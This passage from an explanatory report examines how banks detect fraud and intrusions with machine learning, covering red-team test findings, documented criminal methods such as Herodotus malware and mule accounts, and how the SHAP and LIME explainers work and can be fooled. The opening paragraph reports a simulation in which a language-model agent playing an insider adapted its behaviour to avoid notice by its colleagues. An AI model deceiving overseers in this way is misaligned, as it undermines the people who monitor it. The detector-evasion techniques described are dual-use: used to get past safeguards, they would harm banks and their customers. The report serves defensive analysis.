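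A malicious employee is even harder to recognise, because the account, the office and the working hours are all genuine. Companies may also rely on colleagues to report suspicions. *HBEE* (2026) simulated a company in which large language models played the employees, including an insider who adapted to avoid notice. The median number of colleagues who suspected the insider was zero, compared with two for an innocent employee. The scores from individual user-behaviour classifiers were unaffected, so they did not match the colleagues' suspicions. Human colleagues may judge differently from language models.

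### Sommer and Paxson's case against the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers had published so many network anomaly detectors while operators used so few. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble past examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only what is normal and treats everything else as suspicious, although much new activity on a network is harmless.

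Sommer and Paxson gave several further reasons. A bad book recommendation does a shop little harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Network traffic varies so much that normal behaviour is hard to define. A detector may correctly report that a flow is unusual without showing whether it is an attack, which is what an operator needs to know. They called this a semantic gap. Researchers also had few realistic public datasets for testing their systems. They recommended giving a detector a narrow task and working out exactly what it detects and why.

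They considered evasion a serious problem in theory but thought the other problems were more urgent in practice, because exploiting a particular learned detector takes time and expertise that most attackers would not devote to it.

One argument for learned detectors is that rules alone no longer catch enough attacks. Liu and colleagues note that operators now use learned detectors alongside traditional ones because the learned ones can pick up unknown attacks and attacks in encrypted traffic. Provenance graphs also narrow the semantic gap because an analyst can trace the events that led to an alert. A detector trained on labelled attacks doesn't have to treat everything new as suspicious, though it may miss attacks unlike those in its training data.

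Evaluation is still a problem despite these replies. Ndichu and colleagues found many technically sophisticated alert-screening systems but comparatively little evidence that they remain effective in real security operations centres. Tests on public recordings, such as ProvAgent's, raise a similar doubt. Sommer and Paxson's objection to broad anomaly detection therefore still holds, though it is weaker against a detector with a narrow task and good labels.

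### Whether real attackers need any of this

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against the attacks in research papers. They review recent papers from leading security conferences and present three case studies from practice. The material published with the paper includes 100 phishing pages that had evaded detection and entries to a 2021 competition in evading phishing detectors. They want researchers to describe attackers more precisely and to account for what an attack costs.

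Two later papers largely agree that evasion attacks on network detectors are impractical. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) considers them least practical against detectors that their owners keep retraining. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that a real attacker has no access to the model's gradients, that outsiders can't normally query a network detector, and that the detector's features constrain one another. It regards blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor feedback from it, as the practical threat.

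An attacker can evade a detector without using its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat, though gradients make the search more efficient. NetMasquerade uses no gradients from its target, but it does need the target's responses, so much depends on whether outsiders can query the detector. A detector that visibly drops traffic gives the sender a response each time, even if its designers didn't intend it to.

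Jin and Apostolaki reply instead that secrecy is a poor basis for security and that operators should know how their systems would perform in the worst case. This is a good reason to test against a fully informed attacker, but the success rate from such a test shouldn't be taken as a forecast of how often criminals will succeed.

The absence of known gradient attacks is also weak evidence that attackers won't use them later. If attackers use simple tactics because they take less effort, they may switch once those tactics stop working or sophisticated ones become easier. In 2026, Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, expected that new AI models might increase the frequency, pace and scale of cyberattacks in the near term. It was concerned about how fast these models find software vulnerabilities, not about evasion of detectors, but the models could reduce the skilled work needed for both.

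For now, a bank may be able to reduce its risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that most real applications may not immediately need models that resist such attacks, because robust models are costly and less accurate, and other design choices can remove the risk. One such choice is to hide the detector's decisions from outsiders.

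### What tests on banks have found

Regulators have banks undergo threat-led tests, in which hired attackers, known as the red team, copy the methods of real groups and attack the bank's live systems. According to Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT*, under the European framework, TIBER-EU, only a small control team in the bank knows about the test, and the staff who defend the network, the blue team, do not. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act now requires significant financial firms to undergo such tests. Britain's equivalent of TIBER-EU is CBEST.

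The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026, gives the latest British findings, drawn from 13 assessments in 2025 of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure firms. It reports that firms with poorly tuned monitoring were less able to detect the simulated attacks early. Weaknesses included badly tuned endpoint detection, the software that watches individual machines, and a limited ability to notice data leaving the network. Where firms did not inspect traffic properly, attackers could hide in traffic that seemed legitimate or open outward connections from devices that nobody monitored.

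The attackers' methods resembled the families described above and did not require attacking a model's mathematics. They imitated routine workflows to get in, disguised files and processes, and moved between machines with ordinary remote-access tools after obtaining valid credentials. Malicious insiders were among the threats the tests simulated most often.

The Bank of England counts 469 successful tactics across the 2025 tests, or about 36 per assessment. It doesn't give the number attempted, and a tactic can succeed even if the blue team notices it, so the count can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The findings on detection aren't specific to machine-learning detectors, so a missed attack could have evaded a learned model or a hand-written rule, or hit a machine with no monitoring. The news site FIN reported that the previous year's review also listed detection and response among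 its areas of focus.

In its general lessons from the Norwegian version of TIBER-EU, Norges Bank reports that security is consistently strong on systems exposed to the internet but not always behind them, where an intruder may be able to gain further access or move to other machines. Firms spend heavily on security technology, but some don't adapt it enough to their own systems, which makes warning signs harder to detect and may create a false sense of security. Many firms also use the same security software and providers, so a method of evading a widely used product might work at several banks, although Norges Bank doesn't report a test of this.

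Better figures probably exist in private. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance says that each test summary should record any detections by the blue team. Separate ECB guidance tells the red team to assess whether the bank's detection capabilities were adequate. But the tests are learning exercises with no pass or fail, and the *TIBER Short Read*, from the Dutch and German central banks (DNB and the Bundesbank), explains that participants may choose to share findings anonymously within a trusted community.

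There are no public measurements of how often intruders evade machine-learning detectors in banks. The published reviews show that simulated intruders get past banks' monitoring, often by ordinary means, but they do not show how often such a detector was running at the time or what score it gave the intruders.

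## What criminals are documented to do

Public records of bank crime describe how criminals got the money but rarely include the score that the bank's model gave the payment. They are therefore better evidence of which warning signs criminals avoid than of whether a machine-learning detector missed anything. The recorded methods are mostly simpler than the laboratory attacks.

### Small payments on stolen cards

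Criminals who buy stolen card details often make a tiny payment first to check that the card still works, a practice called card testing. It resembles the probing that researchers simulate with reinforcement learning, but the criminal learns less. An approval shows only that the card is live and that one small payment passed, which is a poor guide to how the bank would score a €500 purchase. Because a small payment looks ordinary on its own, the bank may have to look for patterns across cards, such as a merchant that suddenly submits hundreds of tiny payments.

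Loss statistics are little help in documenting card testing. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, sorts card fraud into five types, none of which is card testing. It counts only cases that caused a loss, so it leaves out declined test charges.

The report shows criminals taking less from each card. In 2025 they used stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by mail in a record 3.2 million cases. The average loss was £132, down from £300 in 2016. UK Finance attributes the drop to one-time passcodes and other authentication checks, although a fraudster trying to stay under a detector's threshold might well choose smaller payments too. Criminals get around these checks by tricking cardholders into revealing the passcode, which they use for a single purchase or to register the card in a digital wallet. It is unknown whether the detector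 also gave these payments a low score.

### The customer's own phone

A login from an unfamiliar device is a useful warning sign, but criminals can avoid it by operating the customer's phone remotely, so that the login comes from the customer's real device and location. Carminati and colleagues gave their simulated attacker access to the victim's device or login, and criminals can now rent software that provides this access.

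Herodotus is Android malware that the Dutch security firm ThreatFabric found in active use in Italy and Brazil. According to ThreatFabric's *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (2025), its developer was advertising it to other criminals while still working on it. The malware collects passwords through fake login screens, intercepts passcodes sent by text message, and lets the criminal fill in a transfer on the customer's phone. While the criminal does this, it can cover the screen with a notice asking the customer to wait, so that the customer neither sees the transfer nor calls the bank.

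Some banks also check how the user types, a form of behavioural biometrics. Remote-control malware usually enters a whole account number at once, which looks mechanical. The Herodotus malware can instead enter the characters one by one with random pauses. ThreatFabric is confident that the aim is to look human, because the software has no technical need for random pauses.

ThreatFabric expects Herodotus's random typing pauses to fool detectors that only measure typing speed, but expects newer systems, which model each user's behaviour, to flag the session anyway. That seems plausible, since the pauses may look human without matching the customer's own typing. ThreatFabric published no test of either prediction, and it named no bank or detector that Herodotus had evaded.

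Press coverage was less careful. The Record's *New Android malware mimics human typing to evade detection, steal money* reported that the malware "evades detection", based on the ThreatFabric report. Biometric Update's *New Android trojan tries to act human to steal your money* added that it varies the timing of its motions, a feature ThreatFabric doesn't describe. ThreatFabric's evidence supports only the claim that a criminal developer has tried to imitate human typing and is selling the result.

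The amount of money such malware takes is also unclear. The fraud-detection company BioCatch, in a foreword to the UK Finance report, says malware and remote access declined in Britain while fraud with stolen devices rose by 112% in 2025. A stolen phone gets past the same device check without any programming. Losses from fraud through online, mobile and telephone banking rose by 15% to £56.2 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance: fraud losses reach GBP 660 mln*, but that figure covers every method, not only malware. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* that account takeover and identity fraud helped push filings with Britain's National Fraud Database above 220,000 in the same six months, a record for a first half.

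### Scams in which the customer sends the money

A criminal who persuades the customer to make the payment doesn't have to imitate the customer. The customer logs in from the usual phone, types in the usual way and passes every authentication check. British banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. A detector can then use only the payment, the recipient, and perhaps signs that someone is coaching the customer.

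British losses from authorised push payment scams rose 22% year on year to £316 million in the first half of 2026, across 138,345 cases, according to UK Finance figures reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m*. These scams accounted for 48% of all payment fraud losses UK Finance recorded, up from 35% in 2020. Investment scams caused the largest losses, at £126 million. Purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that don't exist, made up 69% of cases.

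The banks' checks work better on some scams than on others. When a victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier but receives a criminal's account details, a check that the name matches the account can expose the fraud. These scams fell from over half of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the person the victim intends to pay is the fraudster. Losses from these rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

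UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments, which look normal and make the later, larger ones harder to detect. This is the documented practice closest to the gradual poisoning in the Milan experiment, though the false labels may last much longer because some victims take years to realise they were scammed. Scammers may start small simply to win the victim's trust, with the effect on the bank's model as a by-product.

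Each of these losses got past a bank's controls, but a detector didn't necessarily fail. The model may have correctly flagged the payment, and the customer may have gone ahead despite a warning from the bank. UK Finance says that people who believe in an investment are likely to go ahead. The published totals don't separate these cases from those in which the model gave the payment a low fraud score.

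UK Finance also argues that better detection of traditional fraud is pushing criminals towards scams. The figures for early 2026 fit this: unauthorised losses fell by 2% while scam losses rose. UK Finance has an interest in making this argument, because it wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost. However, an independent review for the Payment Systems Regulator found that the regulator's scam policies, which include compulsory reimbursement, had reduced losses in their first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The regulator's rules cover fewer types of payment and account than UK Finance's totals, so both could be right.

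### Mule accounts

Criminals move stolen money through accounts opened under false names or through money mules, people who let others move funds through their accounts. If the receiving account is established and in a real person's name, the sending bank has little reason to question the payment, and the receiving bank may hold most of the evidence that something is wrong.

The laboratory attackers could not disguise that the recipient was new to the victim. A mule account is also new to the victim, but it looks like an ordinary new recipient.

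British banks disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, according to UK Finance, and BioCatch says that reported mule activity rose by 16%. That rise could reflect more mules or better detection. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) includes anecdotal feedback from banks that criminals use business accounts to receive money. None of these sources reports how many mule accounts a learned model had scored as safe.

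### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves tried to take $951 million from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. *How New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber heist* (Das and Spicer, Reuters, 2016) gives the fullest account of the timing.

The intruders had stolen the login of an employee who operated SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment orders, so the intruders' orders passed authentication. They sent the first on a Thursday evening, when most of the staff in Dhaka had gone home and the Bangladeshi weekend was about to begin.

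| Orders | Value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All 35, first attempt | $951 million | The New York Fed rejected them because of a formatting error, and the thieves corrected and resent them |
| 30 of the resent orders | $850 million | An automated sanctions filter flagged several, and staff then held the payments |
| 1 to Sri Lanka | $20 million | The New York Fed paid it, but other banks queried it and the money came back |
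| 4 to the Philippines | $81 million | The New York Fed paid them, and the money later left the accounts |

A filter and people together thus saved the largest block of money. In a letter quoted in The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role*, the New York Fed said that its software checked orders for formatting and sanctions, and that these checks were not meant to protect customers from unauthorised transfers. The software flagged several orders in a batch of 30. Staff would normally check such flags for sanctions problems, but they saw that the activity itself looked suspicious and decided to ask Bangladesh Bank about it.

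Das and Spicer trace the sanctions alarm to the word "Jupiter". The Philippine accounts were at a branch in Jupiter Street, and a tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions happened to have the same name. The filter was also inconsistent, because the four transfers that went through contained the same word. The New York Fed doesn't explain in its letter why it had cleared them.

The accounts differ in places. The letter dates the sanctions flags to Thursday afternoon, but Das and Spicer's sources say the word raised the alarm during a fuller review on Friday. American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says* cites a Bangladesh Bank document that says the 30 orders were blocked because beneficiary details were missing. The New York Fed knew its own procedures best, but neither side was neutral because Bangladesh was considering a lawsuit.

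The Sri Lankan payment failed because "foundation" was misspelled. Fortune (2016) reports that the mistake led Deutsche Bank, which was routing the money, to ask Bangladesh Bank for clarification, and Bangladesh Bank stopped the payment. Financial Advisor's *Printer error triggered race to halt $1b cyber heist* reports that, according to the receiving bank, the size of the transfer had also raised alarms. People probably noticed the mistake, though software may have flagged the payment first.

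The thieves did the most damage by delaying replies to the New York Fed's queries. The first query reached Dhaka just before 4 a.m. on the weekend. Malware had disabled the printer for SWIFT messages, and the official on duty assumed it was an ordinary fault. When staff finally read the messages on Saturday, it was the weekend in New York, and they emailed their pleas to an address the New York Fed monitored only on weekdays. The thieves did not get the funds until the following Tuesday, so a working telephone contact might have saved much of the $81 million.

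No machine-learning detector is known to have missed the Bangladesh Bank theft. The New York Fed had no system for spotting fraud in real time and usually looked for unusual patterns the next day. Bangladesh Bank had sent it 285 payment orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and none had been to an individual. The thieves made no effort to imitate this pattern, and it turned out that they didn't need to. They sent 35 orders in a day, most of them to individuals, which a simple anomaly detector would probably have flagged.

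The US Department of Justice's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted* lists the theft among its allegations, but an indictment is not a conviction. In Bangladesh, the investigators' report in the criminal case was postponed for the hundredth time in November 2026, according to the news site bdnews24.com (2026).

### Criminals' use of AI

Claims that criminals use AI against banks are easier to find than documented cases. In their joint foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use AI to make impersonation scams more convincing and to present deepfakes when opening accounts. They also mention "selfie injections", in which a fraudster feeds false images into an identity check. Both companies sell fraud-detection technology. Their claims may be true, but readers cannot check them from the foreword, which names no bank, criminal case or defeated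 product.

Other 2026 evidence is indirect. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) cites Barclays research in which 78% of British adults believed AI had made scams more convincing, a measure of public opinion rather than of what criminals did. Feedback from banks to Open Banking Limited suggests that fraud is becoming more sophisticated without changing fundamentally, and that social engineering still causes most of it.

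In the laboratory studies, an adversarial example is an input changed in a way the attacker has calculated will lower the model's score. Even a confirmed deepfake would not necessarily qualify, because a criminal can generate a lifelike face without knowing anything about the model that checks it. None of the cases above shows that a criminal made such a calculation. Herodotus comes closest in purpose, but its random pauses are a programmer's guess about what looks human.

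This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers prefer simple tactics. But it is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a payment chosen with a surrogate model could look the same in a bank's records as one chosen by luck or experience. Proof would probably have to come from the criminal's side, for example a surrogate model on a seized computer, or from a bank that noticed someone systematically testing its responses.

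## How explanations of a score are computed, and how they fail

When an analyst opens an alert, the screen usually shows the payment, its score and some indication of why the score is high. A typical explanation lists the few features that moved the score most, each with a weight. For example, a new payee may have raised the score, while a familiar device lowered it. Some systems also show a rule that the payment broke, or similar past cases and how they ended.

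Nobody can read the reasons for a score directly from a random forest with hundreds of trees, so a second program, the explainer, works them out by observing how the score depends on the features. Researchers call the resulting weights a feature attribution. According to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), SHAP and LIME are the two most widely used explainers of this kind.

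### Dividing a score among the features

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.70 to a large payment to a new payee. The explainer finds the following scores when it includes only some of this information:

| Features included | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Large amount only | 0.30 |
| New payee only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

The two features together raise the score by 0.60, and the explainer divides this rise between them. The amount adds 0.20 if the explainer includes it first (from 0.10 to 0.30) and 0.50 if it comes second (from 0.20 to 0.70), so its attribution is the average, 0.35. The payee adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.25, and the two attributions sum to 0.60.

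Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on this calculation, which comes from a part of game theory that divides a payoff among cooperating players. For $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average contribution over every possible ordering:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(B_R \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(B_R\big)\Big]$$

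Here $R$ is one of the $n!$ orderings of the features, $B_R$ is the group of features that come before feature $i$ in $R$, and $v$ is the score when the explainer includes only the features in a given group. The term in square brackets is the amount that feature $i$ adds to the score of $B_R$. With two features there are two orderings, and the formula gives the averages in the example.

Lundberg and Lee show that only these values satisfy three conditions at once. The attributions and the baseline must add up to the score, a missing feature must get an attribution of zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), written from an internal auditor's perspective, describes SHAP as well suited to compliance because of such guarantees.

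The numbers are still easy to misread. An analyst who learns that the customer has paid this payee before might subtract 0.25 and expect a score of 0.45. The model would return 0.30, because the large amount matters much less when the payee isn't new. SHAP divides the effect of this interaction between the two features and doesn't show that they interact.

Exact calculation becomes impractical because the number of feature groups doubles with each added feature, reaching almost 17 million with 24 features. KernelSHAP tests a sample of groups and estimates the values by regression. TreeSHAP uses the structure of tree-based models to calculate the values efficiently.

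The explainer also needs a way to leave a feature out, because most models need a value in every field. It usually fills the gap with values from a reference set of other payments and averages the scores. Lundberg and Lee note that this shortcut assumes the features are independent. The aggregated features of a bank account are not, so the explainer may run the model on impossible records, such as one whose mean doesn't match its total and count.

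### Fitting a simple model around one payment

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME a year earlier. LIME makes many altered copies of the payment, asks the model to score them, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to those scores. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. Formally, LIME chooses

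$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the bank's model, $g$ is a candidate from the set $G$ of simple models, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by limiting the number of features. The error $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of squared differences between the two models' scores, weighted by each copy's closeness $\pi_x$ to the payment.

In the example, suppose LIME gives the original payment a weight of 1 and halves the weight for each feature it removes. The best-fitting sum then gives 0.40 to the amount and 0.30 to the payee, compared with SHAP's 0.35 and 0.25. It also predicts a score of 0.67 for the payment instead of the true 0.70. Both methods use the same four scores but average them differently. In practice, LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same payment can also differ.

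Ribeiro and colleagues note that if the model behaves irregularly even for payments very similar to the one being explained, there may be no simple sum that describes it faithfully. An analyst can't tell from the coefficients alone how well the sum fits, but LIME can estimate this, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the estimate to the user.

### Why the weights are not evidence of fraud

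Neither method uses any information about whether the payment was fraudulent. A customer who buys a car from a private seller also makes a large payment to a new payee. If the model gives that payment a score of 0.70 for the same reasons as a theft, SHAP assigns the false alarm the same attributions of 0.35 and 0.25.

Explanations can still reveal that a model has learned something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on new examples. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts with that word happened to be about atheism. A fraud team might similarly find that its model depends on a quirk of how the bank stores records.

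Explanations can also differ between two models that perform equally well. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, trained several models on the IEEE-CIS dataset of online payments. XGBoost and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, reached almost the same PR-AUC, 0.469 and 0.467. Yet the SHAP rankings of their most important features showed no significant correlation (−0.145). Part of the disagreement probably comes from unreliable explanations of the LSTM. Even so, an analyst who treats one model's ranking as a description of how fraud works could get a different description from an equally good model.

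### Tests on fraud data

Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, compared SHAP and LIME on the IEEE-CIS data. They used the 24 features whose meaning was at least partly public and trained eight models, two of them without fraud labels. Their benchmark for the explanations was the ten features with the largest weights in a logistic regression. For the supervised models, LIME's top ten features for one transaction included seven from the benchmark, and SHAP's included eight. SHAP's ranking was also closer to the benchmark on average.

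A difference of one feature on one transaction is weak evidence about which method is more reliable. The benchmark is also doubtful, because features that a logistic regression ignores may be useful in a random forest. The logistic regression was itself a poor detector, with a reported area under the ROC curve of 0.533. The researchers also found that, with many categorical features, the prediction of LIME's simple model often differed considerably from the real score.

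Psychoula and colleagues also timed a single explanation, in seconds. The SHAP columns show two sizes of reference set.

| Model | SHAP, 600 records | SHAP, 4,000 records | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.8 | 26.4 | 4.4 |
| Neural network | 6.3 | 33.8 | 4.4 |
| Random forest | 22.7 | 221.7 | 4.6 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 120.0 | 241.8 | 5.2 |

They concluded that SHAP is more reliable and LIME is faster, and suggested LIME for live decisions and SHAP for later checks and compliance. The advice on speed is out of date for tree-based models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says LIME takes more computation than TreeSHAP, and Uddin and Aziz report that their combined model produces a score in less than 6 milliseconds, including the SHAP calculation.

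The choice of reference set remains a problem, since it can change the explanation and no set is obviously right for fraud. Psychoula and colleagues explained the same transaction once against genuine payments only and once against frauds only. The explanations of simpler models, such as logistic regression and a single decision tree, stayed fairly consistent, while those of the random forest, the boosted trees and the neural network changed more. An amount of €2,500 may be the main reason for a high score when the payment is compared with ordinary payments, but unremarkable when it is compared with known frauds. An analyst therefore needs to know what the bank is comparing the payment with.

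Uddin and Aziz tested stability by ranking the features by importance in 30 random samples of 200 payments and measuring agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. XGBoost with TreeSHAP scored 0.99, while the LSTM scored 0.50 and another neural network, a transformer, scored 0.51. A fourth model scored 1.00, but its explanations concerned 64 internal quantities that no analyst could interpret. The test covers overall rankings, so it doesn't show how stable the explanation of a single payment is.

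They also tested whether the listed features drive the score. Removing XGBoost's top five features lowered its area under the ROC curve by 0.19, so those features mattered. But keeping only those five gave an area of 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers describe the LSTM's almost identical 0.49 as near chance, yet call XGBoost's explanations highly faithful. An analyst who sees a list of five features may therefore see important reasons for the score but not enough to reconstruct it.

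Research on other data doesn't settle whether LIME or SHAP is better. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME's explanations noisier on business data that included loan applications. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME's rankings matched the models' behaviour slightly better than SHAP's on data about house prices and wine ratings.

### Models that need no separate explanation

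A bank can avoid these problems by using a model that people can interpret directly. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explanations added afterwards are not necessarily faithful to the model. She recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead.

Two options are a small decision tree and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from selected pairs of features. On a simplified scale, the example payment's score could be a baseline of 0.10, plus 0.20 for the amount, 0.10 for the payee and 0.30 for the combination. This breakdown is more useful to an analyst than SHAP's two numbers because it shows that the combination caused half of the rise. It is also the model's actual calculation, so there is no approximation to check.

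How much detection a bank would lose is unclear. In the 2021 comparison, a single decision tree had an area under the ROC curve of 0.706, almost the same as the boosted trees' 0.709, but the researchers don't report the tree's size. Uddin and Aziz used many more features and found a wide gap between their simplest model, logistic regression, with a PR-AUC of 0.17, and XGBoost, with 0.47. They suggest explainable boosting machines for banks that want the lowest compliance risk, even if detection is somewhat worse, but leave the comparison for future work.

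A readable model also needs readable features. Many IEEE-CIS columns have names like "M1" because the data's owner keeps their meaning secret, and an analyst would learn nothing from a sum of several hundred such columns. Simplicity also does not protect a model from attack. Logistic regression was the easiest detector to evade in the bank study by Carminati and colleagues.

### Frauds that nobody explains

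If a bank explains only the scores of payments it reviews, it produces no explanation for an evasive payment that it approves automatically. Suppose the thief in the example sends a smaller amount and the score drops from 0.70 to 0.20, below the review band. No analyst sees the payment, so better explanations would not help catch it.

Generating an explanation anyway would not necessarily help. A faithful one would show that the new payee raised the score by 0.10 and that the amount looked normal. It would describe the model's mistake accurately but add no information about the fraud beyond what the model already had.

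Software might still find signs of evasion in the attributions that the score alone does not show. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) evaluates attacks partly by how many of the altered records have at least one feature with an unusual SHAP value. A bank could run a similar check on approved payments too. But because fraud is rare, even a small false-alarm rate would add many genuine payments to the review queue.

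### Explanations that hide what a model does

In the best-known attack on SHAP and LIME, the attacker is the model's owner, not a fraudster. Slack and colleagues imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and has to let a regulator test it. The regulator can submit records and see the decisions, but can't inspect the model itself.

The attack exploits the artificial records that both explainers create. Because many of them are unlike any real record, the company can train a second classifier to recognise them. It then gives the regulator the combined model

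$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the discriminatory model and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from $f$, while the explainer mostly describes $\psi$.

The researchers tested this with models whose decisions depended only on race or gender. The table shows how often the attack moved importance from that feature to a harmless one. The last column shows how often the model disguised against SHAP still made the same decision as the original.

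| Data | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defendants' risk of reoffending | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applications | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The disguise used against LIME did not change any of the model's decisions. SHAP was harder to fool, partly because its attributions must add up to the score. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, the attack stopped race from ranking as the most important feature in only 67% to 71% of cases.

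An outside fraudster can't rebuild the bank's model in this way. None of the tests used payment data. The attack matters more to a bank that buys a fraud model from a vendor and can only submit payments to it, because that bank is in the same position as the regulator. Someone who could read the code would find the switch between the two models.

In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) propose a way to detect the switch from outside. The auditor collects real records and the model's decisions on them, then compares the model's decision on each artificial record with its decisions on the most similar real ones. If these disagree much more often for artificial records than for real ones, the model is probably treating the explainer differently. In their tests, the method detected the attack and exposed the hidden features.

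Other defences make the artificial records more realistic, so a classifier can't recognise them as easily. One variant of LIME uses rules written by experts, similar to those that define feasible examples, but it works only on discrete data. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack.

An owner can also mislead an auditor without a hidden switch. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that SHAP values depend on how a feature is encoded, such as how the owner groups its values into categories. The owner can choose an encoding that makes a protected feature look less important even though the model still uses it.

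Other attacks change the input instead of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises research in which a tiny change to an input left a neural network's prediction nearly the same but greatly changed its explanation. This works because the score of some networks is made up of many flat pieces joined at edges. Crossing an edge barely changes the score but abruptly changes its slope, which gradient-based explanations measure. A fraudster could in principle use this to give a reviewed payment a reassuring explanation. But the results concern gradient-based explanations, so they don't show that it would work against TreeSHAP, and the fraudster would still have to be able to make the altered payment.

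### Explanations that reveal too much

For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

where $w_i$ is the model's weight for the feature, $x_i$ is the payment's value and $E[x_i]$ is the average. Anyone who knows the explanation, the payment and the average can work out the weight, and so learn how strongly the model relies on that feature. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can instead work out another customer's value from that customer's explanation.

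*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, a 2026 survey, describes a proof that such reconstruction can be error-free for linear regression. It also describes an attack on more complex models, in which the attacker submits their own records to learn how features relate to explanations, then uses someone else's explanation to estimate that person's private data. The researchers tested it on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable, and the attack was more reliable at recovering the features that mattered most to the model.

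Gul and Homayounvala (2026), in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, studied a different leak on the IEEE-CIS data by testing whether SHAP values reveal that a transaction was in the training set. Their attacker guessed correctly 61.67% of the time, against 50% by chance. This was close to a worst case, because the attacker had trained on explanations whose origin was already known and the researchers had deliberately let the model memorise its data. They had also balanced the numbers of frauds and genuine payments.

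They then simulated three banks that train a shared model without pooling their data, and added random noise to its explanations. The noise lowered the attacker's accuracy from 51.58% to 49.75%, but even the higher figure is hard to distinguish from guessing in a test of 1,200 explanations, so the noise had little measurable privacy benefit. It also pushed two of the ten most important features out of the top ten, so an analyst would have seen a less accurate explanation.

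These studies measure losses of privacy, not how much an explanation would help someone evade a detector. An explanation could help considerably, because an attribution list immediately shows which features affected the score, while the simulated fraudster in FRAUD-RLA had to learn this from declined payments. A bank can limit this risk by showing detailed attributions only to analysts, so that an outsider would need an accomplice or a compromised machine to see them.

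### An attack designed around the reviewer

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, designed an attack to get past the model while leaving alone the fields that a reviewer is likely to check. The researchers, who worked at Sony, modified three published attacks that look for the smallest successful change to a record. Their version measures the size of a change as

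$$n = \left\lVert p\left(\alpha h + \beta\left[(1-h)(1-v) + hv\right]\right)\right\rVert_\gamma$$

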